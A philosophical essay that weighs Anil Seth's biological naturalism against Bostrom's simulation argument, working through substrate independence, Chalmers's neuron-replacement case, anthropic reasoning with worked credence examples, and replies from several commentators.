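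Chalmers thinks the motive for running simulations is obvious. People already run them for science, engineering and prediction, and scientists who could easily simulate whole universes would want to try out different laws of nature. That is a good reason to expect simulations, but less clearly a reason to expect billions of conscious people with lives like ours, including the miserable ones. The disagreement also helps us judge Seth's objection, because it separates the doubt about consciousness from the doubt about motives. Godfrey-Smith's doubt about consciousness reduces the probability that we are simulated only to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. It becomes negligible only when he adds his view of what simulators would bother to do, which does not depend on biology.

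### Evidence from inside a simulation

Seth's case for premise 1 depends on what scientists have learned about brains and cells. If we are simulated, they have been studying simulated brains and cells, and the physics of the simulators' world may differ from ours, as Bostrom says. It is then unclear what we can learn from our biology about which of the simulators' machines are conscious.

Bostrom faces a similar problem, since his estimates of future computing power come from our physics. He answers it in his FAQ by considering both possibilities. If we are not simulated, we can trust the physics, and his argument works. If we are simulated, his third proposition is true. Either way, at least one of the three propositions is true, which is all he set out to show.

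Seth can't use this answer. If we are not simulated, he can trust the biological evidence, and it supports premise 1. But if we are digital simulations, premise 1 is false, because we are conscious. So he can't conclude that we are not simulated by considering both possibilities. It would help a little if we were in a faithful ancestor-simulation, since our cells would then resemble those of the simulators' ancestors, but Seth's inference from cells to consciousness would still contain a mistake. The biology is therefore a good reason to accept premise 1 for someone who starts out thinking that we are probably not simulated, but it is much less useful against someone who starts out thinking that we probably are.

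Summers and Arvan consider this objection to their own argument and reply that physicists haven't found our world to be digital. Space and time are continuous in relativity, and no experimental evidence yet supports the theories that would make them discrete. This reply doesn't seem to help much, because Bostrom expects simulators to fake the appearance of physics rather than compute all of it, so a simulated world could look continuous even if it were digital. Their better reply is that even if the world around us were digital, our consciousness might not be, because we could be biosims.

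Barta argues that if consciousness might be possible only outside simulations, we should also consider that it might be possible only inside them. Carbon brains would then be unconscious, and only silicon simulations of carbon brains would have experiences. We can't rule this out by pointing to our own carbon brains, since they might be simulated. If so, our being conscious would prove that we are simulated. Barta adds two more possibilities, that the same structure is conscious in any material and that consciousness arises only where a simulation meets the world that runs it. He concludes that the possibilities cancel out, so our being conscious is no evidence for or against our being simulated. Unlike Chalmers, he reaches this conclusion without assuming substrate independence.

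The cancelling works only if consciousness is about as likely to be confined to simulations as to be excluded from them. Barta treats the two alike because we have access to the experiences of only one material, the one we are made of, whatever that is. But Seth gives reasons for thinking a simulation leaves out something that matters, such as metabolism or continuous electrical fields. Nobody has given comparable reasons for thinking a living brain lacks something its simulation has. Barta himself says the simulation-only view doesn't deserve high credence, and if it deserves less than Seth's view, consciousness remains some evidence against our being simulated.

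Doubts about our evidence are also a problem for people who believe the simulation hypothesis. Godfrey-Smith asks why anyone who suspects that hidden agents control their memories should keep trusting those memories, or their background knowledge about computers. Chalmers replies that objects in a simulation are real, though made of digital information, so most of our beliefs would still be true.

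### What follows if we are unsure

Few people are certain about premise 1, so consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are no biosims and you give substrate independence a credence of 0.2. If it is true, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every unsimulated one, and everybody in them is conscious. If it is false, no simulated person is conscious.

In his appendices, Chalmers says that your credence in being simulated should equal the fraction of human-like conscious beings that you expect to be simulated. Here that is:

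0.2 × 1,000/1,001 + 0.8 × 0 ≈ 0.2

If you were sure of substrate independence, the answer would be about 0.999. So Seth's objection makes a large difference, even though you are only 80% persuaded by it.

This assumes that your own existence is no evidence about whether substrate independence is true. It is evidence if you accept the self-indication assumption, the rule that you should favour hypotheses on which more people exist who might be you. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* illustrates the rule with a coin toss that creates one person on heads and ten on tails. If you know only that the toss created you, the rule makes tails ten times as likely as heads. The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who actually exist. Since the toss was bound to create somebody, you learn nothing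 from existing, and heads and tails each keep a probability of one half.

In the simulation example, there are 1,001 conscious people if substrate independence is true for every one if it is false. The self-indication assumption multiplies each credence by the number of people:

- substrate independence true: 0.2 × 1,001 = 200.2
- substrate independence false: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Simulated people account for 200 of the total of 201, so your credence that you are simulated should be 200/201, or about 0.995. You would have to be 99.9% confident in premise 1 for that credence to fall to a half. With a million simulated histories for each unsimulated one, you would have to be even more confident.

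Bostrom's indifference principle applies once you know what fraction of people are simulated. He says it isn't a general method for choosing between hypotheses about the world, so it doesn't settle which rule to use.

One strange consequence of the self-sampling assumption is the doomsday argument. If humanity is going to last for billions of years, you are surprisingly early among all the people who will ever live, so being born this early is evidence that humanity will end soon. The self-indication assumption cancels this out, because it favours futures with more people. The self-sampling assumption also requires you to decide whom you might have been picked from, which changes the result in the simulation example. If you count only conscious people, your credence in being simulated stays at 0.2. If you count every human-like figure, conscious or not, then only one figure in 1,001 is conscious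 if substrate independence is false, but all of them are if it is true. Finding that you are conscious then raises your credence in substrate independence from 0.2 to about 0.996, and your credence in being simulated is again about 0.995. Seth therefore needs to leave unconscious figures out of the count. That seems right, since they have no experiences that you could have had.

The standard complaint against the self-indication assumption is that it lets people settle scientific questions by counting observers. In a well-known thought experiment, physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Some defenders of the assumption accept this result as less bad than the alternatives. Similarly,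 in the simulation example, someone who started out thinking substrate independence was 20% likely could use the assumption to tell Seth it was 99.6% likely, without learning anything new about brains or computers.

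## Replies in defence of substrate independence

### Replacing neurons one at a time

If there were a good argument for substrate independence, a credence of 0.2 in it would be too low. The best-known candidate is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons with silicon parts, one at a time. Each part responds to every input exactly as the neuron it replaced would have. In the end her brain is all silicon, but its parts interact as the neurons did and she behaves as she always has.

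Chalmers imagines replacing a woman's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. If silicon can't support experience, her consciousness must disappear at some point during the replacement. It could vanish all at once, but it is hard to believe that a single neuron could make that difference. It could also fade. Halfway through, she would look closely at a ripe tomato and sincerely call it bright red, though she experienced only a dull pink. She would reason as well as anyone, yet be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes her experience wouldn't change at all.

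In a companion argument, a switch passes control of a person's body back and forth between her own brain and a silicon duplicate. If the two produced different colour experiences, the colour she saw when looking at a tomato would change with each switch, yet she would never notice.

Seth presents the neuron-replacement argument partly as a slippery slope, in which replacing every neuron should make no difference if replacing one makes none. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a review on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, points out that Chalmers expressly rejects this reading. Such reasoning fails for a heap of sand, which is still a heap after losing one grain but not after losing enough of them. Chalmers allows that consciousness might change by degrees, and argues that the halfway cases are implausible in themselves.

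Seth cites Block's charge that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on its substrate, the woman's experience would change whatever she said about it. According to the Meditations on Digital Minds reviewer, Block has since changed his mind about the charge. The reviewer defends Chalmers's method as an ordinary one in philosophy, in which a philosopher describes a case, asks what people would say about it before they have a theory, and counts it against a theory if the theory implies something else. That seems right, but the argument is then only as strong as people's judgement about the case. Seth has already accepted a similar case, since if no simulation is conscious, a perfect simulation of the woman would call the tomato bright red and experience nothing. Anyone who believes that may not be much troubled by the halfway stage, though it is a little odder because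 a conscious person is misjudging her own experience.

Seth also says that a person's experience can change without her experiencing the change. In experiments on change blindness, people miss large changes in what they see. The reviewer replies that those people weren't attending to the thing that changed, whereas Chalmers's subject is staring at it. The fading argument also requires only that she be right about her present experience, not that she notice a change.

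Godfrey-Smith and Cao doubt that neurons could be replaced with silicon parts as Chalmers describes. Metabolism, electromagnetic fields and precise timing all influence what neurons do, so a brain with silicon parts would work differently and eventually behave differently. Chalmers's puzzle arises only if a person's behaviour stays the same while their experience fades. Cao points out that a silicon part would need a great many nitric oxide detectors. The same problem applies to dopamine and noradrenaline, which, as Seth notes, act over large areas of the brain. A part that replaced a neuron that fires to limit metabolic damage would have no such damage of its own, so it would have to calculate when the neuron would have needed to fire.

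These are good reasons to think that nobody will ever perform the operation. But Chalmers concludes only that if two systems have the same functional organisation, they have the same experiences. As the reviewer says, this leaves open which materials can have that organisation, so Chalmers could be right even if silicon can't have it. Seth answers in a footnote that we learn little about the real world by "just imagining" situations that the laws of nature probably forbid. But his examples don't quite show that these laws probably forbid the replacement. A silicon part with an enormous number of nitric oxide detectors would be extremely hard to build, but no law of nature seems to rule it out. The part also needn't match the neuron perfectly. Some events in cells are random, so a neuron wouldn't respond in exactly the same way twice. A part should be good enough if its responses differ from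 the neuron's by no more than the neuron's own responses differ from each other.

David Reichert, a former computational neuroscientist, makes the related point in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* (2025) that fine biological details may affect exactly what an experience is like without affecting whether there is one. A machine might never see as he does but still have visual experiences of its own. Bostrom's argument requires a bit more than this, because his formula counts observers with human-type experiences, but small differences from human experience wouldn't undermine it.

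A simulation avoids the practical difficulty because it only has to calculate these processes, but it is less like Chalmers's case. Each of his silicon parts is a physical object that acts on its neighbours, whereas a simulated neuron is a set of numbers that a processor updates. One could try to connect the two cases by extending the surgery. One chip would replace two neurons, then a thousand, until a single computer calculated what the whole brain would have done and sent the results to the woman's muscles. She would still behave as before, and the puzzle about fading would recur at every stage.

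Whether this works depends on what counts as a part. Derek Shiller, whom Seth cites, worries that if we can divide a system into parts however we like, the water in a bucket could briefly have the same functional organisation as a brain. He therefore requires, among other things, that parts play their roles through their own causal powers, and he argues that current neural network models don't meet his requirements. If he is right, simulated neurons probably don't meet them either, in which case a simulated brain lacks the organisation that Chalmers's conclusion is about. This seems a more serious obstacle for Bostrom than nitric oxide, because the simulators can't remove it by adding detail.

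### Simulated calculators

A common answer to Seth's point about simulated rain is that simulated calculators really calculate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* adds that you can play the game *Adventure* on a simulated Atari console, and concludes that "simulations of computation are instantiations of computation".

Seth and his critic agree that a good enough simulation of a brain has experiences if having an experience consists in carrying out the right computation. But the reply gives no reason to think that it does. Another reader in the same discussion feels that consciousness resembles thinking and that thinking seems computational, but admits they haven't seen "a really compelling version" of the argument.

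Even if experience is computational, the way a system computes its results might matter for consciousness. One calculator might find that 91 divided by 7 is 13 by long division, and another by looking it up in a table, but we would normally say that both divide. Seth notes that when a process is not a Turing computation, a digital simulation of it will typically use different computations even if it gets the same results.

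Mortal computation raises the same issue. In earlier work that Seth cites, the consciousness researcher Johannes Kleiner argued that if computational functionalism is true, the computations that produce consciousness must be mortal, so ordinary AI can't be conscious. But on some versions of computational functionalism, a good enough simulation of those computations on an ordinary computer should be conscious. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the simulation performs different computations from the brain, which would let Seth resist the calculator reply without denying that consciousness is computational. Bostrom could partly answer this, since a program that copies a brain synapse by synapse reproduces many of the brain's intermediate steps as well as its final behaviour.

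Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, gives a better reason to think that experience is like division. Some biological naturalists hold that computers will never match the abilities of a conscious animal, perhaps not even a frog's. Others hold that a computer could match them all and still feel nothing. A biological naturalist who grants that simulated people would behave like real ones has to take the second view. Schwitzgebel objects that this view deprives consciousness of its importance in psychology, since two beings might learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well though only one has any experiences. He thinks this is possible but that biological naturalists need to argue for it.

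Seth suggests that every conscious experience brings together signals from the body and its surroundings to guide action that keeps the organism alive. But a simulated brain would do the same for its simulated body, so he has to add that this isn't enough for consciousness unless the system is really alive. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, an article for the IAI, Godfrey-Smith suggests that the make-up of a nervous system might make only a fine-grained difference to thinking but a big difference to feeling. This position is coherent, but Schwitzgebel wants an argument for it.

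Schwitzgebel also argues from aliens. The observable universe plausibly contains many species that behave in sophisticated ways and are made of many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only we and a few others were conscious. Seth can accept this, since he doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon, and any aliens that had evolved would be alive. Schwitzgebel replies that once we allow that some differences in material don't matter, anyone who thinks other differences do must explain why. Seth's explanation is that living aliens would maintain themselves and computers don't.

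### Why would experience require life?

Most respondents to Seth's article ask why life should be necessary for consciousness. In *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that biological naturalists must find a property that standard, non-living AI systems can't have and show that consciousness requires it. The philosopher Leonard Dung analyses Seth's arguments in much the same way in his commentary. According to the Meditations on Digital Minds review, Dung finds no good reason in the article to think that any of Seth's candidate properties is necessary for consciousness.

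Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that most of the candidates are unique to living things. Engineers already use the free energy principle to design AI, some brain-like chips work in continuous time, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), Schwitzgebel argues that even a standard AI system could be autopoietic, or self-producing, in a minimal way. His example is a robot that orders and replaces its own parts and can snap together a new leg. Seth objected in *Stuff Matters*, his published response to the commentaries, that the robot depends on ready-made components. Schwitzgebel answers that people also depend on their surroundings for the amino acids and vitamins they can't make. He thinks there is a spectrum from non-living to living, with "semi-biological" machines in between.

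These examples count against the claim that only living things can be conscious, but they do less to help Bostrom. A robot that rebuilds its own leg is not a digital simulation, and a program that simulates the robot doesn't rebuild anything. To object to Bostrom, Seth needs only a property that digital simulations lack, even if some non-living machines have it. Predictive processing won't do, since an ordinary computer can carry it out, but continuous electrical fields and physical self-maintenance might. A posthuman computer could repair itself, but it would be maintaining itself, not the simulated people, who could all disappear without affecting the repairs.

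Kleiner, who welcomes Seth's project, sees a dilemma for it. If biological naturalists name definite properties, they may have to count near-future machines as alive. If they instead keep appealing to whatever machines can't yet do, their position only follows the current limits of machines. He suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description shared by conscious beings makes them conscious. A formal description, such as a computer program, represents a system as a mathematical object. That claim would rule out conscious ancestor-simulations, because a simulation can copy a brain only by way of a formal description. But Kleiner's definition gives no reason to think that biological naturalism, so defined, is true.

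Seth's critics press him harder on whether consciousness requires any of these properties. The Meditations on Digital Minds reviewer quotes two commentaries on this. Matthias Michel writes that sponges, bacteria and yeast minimise free energy too, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Fleming and Shea ask for a test of whether Seth's properties are present only when consciousness is. That seems too strict for a necessary condition. A brain needs oxygen to be conscious, but it also uses oxygen in dreamless sleep, and Seth already says that many living things may not be conscious. However, we know oxygen is necessary because people pass out without it, and nobody can do the matching experiment with life, which would mean taking away a brain's life while leaving everything else it does in place.

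Seth mentions one idea that might provide evidence of the right kind. The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, produce strong electromagnetic fields that may influence how neurons fire, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields. If so, one part of metabolism would differ between conscious and unconscious brains, and a simulated mitochondrion would produce no field. Seth treats this only as an intriguing hint. If the fields affect experience only by changing how neurons fire, a simulation could include that change.

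Seth also speculates that all experience might rest on a "formless feeling of simply 'being alive'", which would connect life with every kind of experience. The reviewer thinks this is obvious nonsense and sees no reason to propose it except that it might support biological naturalism. That judgement is harsh, but feeling alive wouldn't show that one is alive, just as people can feel watched when nobody is watching them.

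Seth's more general answer is that the more we can explain about experience by facts about life, the more plausible it becomes that experience needs life. Similarly, people stopped thinking that life needed a vital force as biologists explained more of what living things do. Reichert asks why it should matter to consciousness that animals are made of cells that regenerate. Staying alive may explain a lot about human experience without being necessary for every kind of experience. Feathers explain a good deal about how birds fly, but bats fly without them. Seth suggests that some living things might not be conscious, perhaps because they don't combine many kinds of signal in order to survive. But then the combining might be what matters, and a computer might be able to do it.

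Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth that biology matters but thinks Seth is wrong to focus on prediction. According to the ambitious versions of predictive processing, animals act to make their sensory signals less surprising. A male funnel-web spider can spend years in his den, ambushing prey and meeting few surprises. But he has to leave it to mate, and natural selection favours the spiders that take the risk. In his book *Being You*, Seth answers similar cases by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping things the same. His other example is corals that release eggs and sperm into the sea. A coral never finds out whether it chose a good moment, so good timing can't make its later signals more predictable. He thinks that perception serves action and that Seth's framework wrongly treats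 action as serving perception.

If Godfrey-Smith is right, Seth loses his main way of linking living cells to experience, though his doubts about digital computation could survive. Other ways of linking biology to consciousness also have gaps. Schwitzgebel took Godfrey-Smith's earlier paper *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* to suggest that consciousness might require metabolism, and in particular the spontaneous motion of molecules. Godfrey-Smith replied that he was mainly trying to identify what in animals might help us understand consciousness. In another commentary, Cao, Gottlieb and Moore propose that a conscious being must have its own internal, integrated evaluations. Schwitzgebel thinks that a sophisticated robot might have them. A simulated human might seem to have them too, since it would look for food and avoid injury, but a biological naturalist can reply that nothing really goes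 well or badly for it.

### Critics who don't defend substrate independence

Few of these critics defend Bostrom's assumption. Kleiner and Godfrey-Smith want a better biological naturalism. Reichert says that he isn't arguing for computational functionalism, and the Meditations on Digital Minds reviewer is sceptical of it. The commentary *Steam-engine naturalism* calls Seth's perspective "problematic", both as a way of confining consciousness to biological systems and as a refutation of artificial consciousness. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, comes closer to defending substrate independence. It points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and very simple systems with unexpected abilities, and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious. But not knowing where the limits are doesn't make a digital simulation conscious. Kleiner's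 and Godfrey-Smith's commentaries and the review are about AI and don't mention Bostrom.

Reichert thinks Seth's arguments support uncertainty about conscious AI, not Seth's verdict that it is unlikely. At the end of his article, Seth claims only that biological naturalism is "no more speculative than computational functionalism". If someone took this to mean even odds on substrate independence, their credence in being simulated would be about a half in the earlier example with a thousand simulated histories for each real one, leaving the self-indication assumption aside. The reviewer was slightly less inclined to accept biological naturalism after reading the article, reasoning that Seth would have used stronger arguments from neuroscience if there were any. Defenders of substrate independence can't appeal to a consensus, however. Bostrom called his version of the assumption "quite widely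 accepted", but the reviewer reports that only about a third of respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted functionalism of any kind.

Reichert and Dung point out that a machine could be conscious even if computational functionalism were false, because silicon might be a suitable material for some other reason. Refuting computational functionalism would therefore not prove that digital simulations are unconscious. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that most proposed links between biology and consciousness don't settle whether AI could be conscious. It offers one that would settle it, the "biological requirement", which says that the laws of nature allow only things with biological states to be conscious. Seth's positive case would have to support a claim this strong to rule out conscious simulations.

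But the possibility that silicon is a suitable material supports the case for conscious AI more than it supports Bostrom's argument. If a chip is conscious because of what it is made of, its experiences needn't match the life of the person it is simulating, since the same chip could run a weather forecast or a simulation of Napoleon's retreat from Moscow. Bostrom needs simulated people to have human-type experiences, so the program has to determine what the experiences are like, and Seth would dispute that too.
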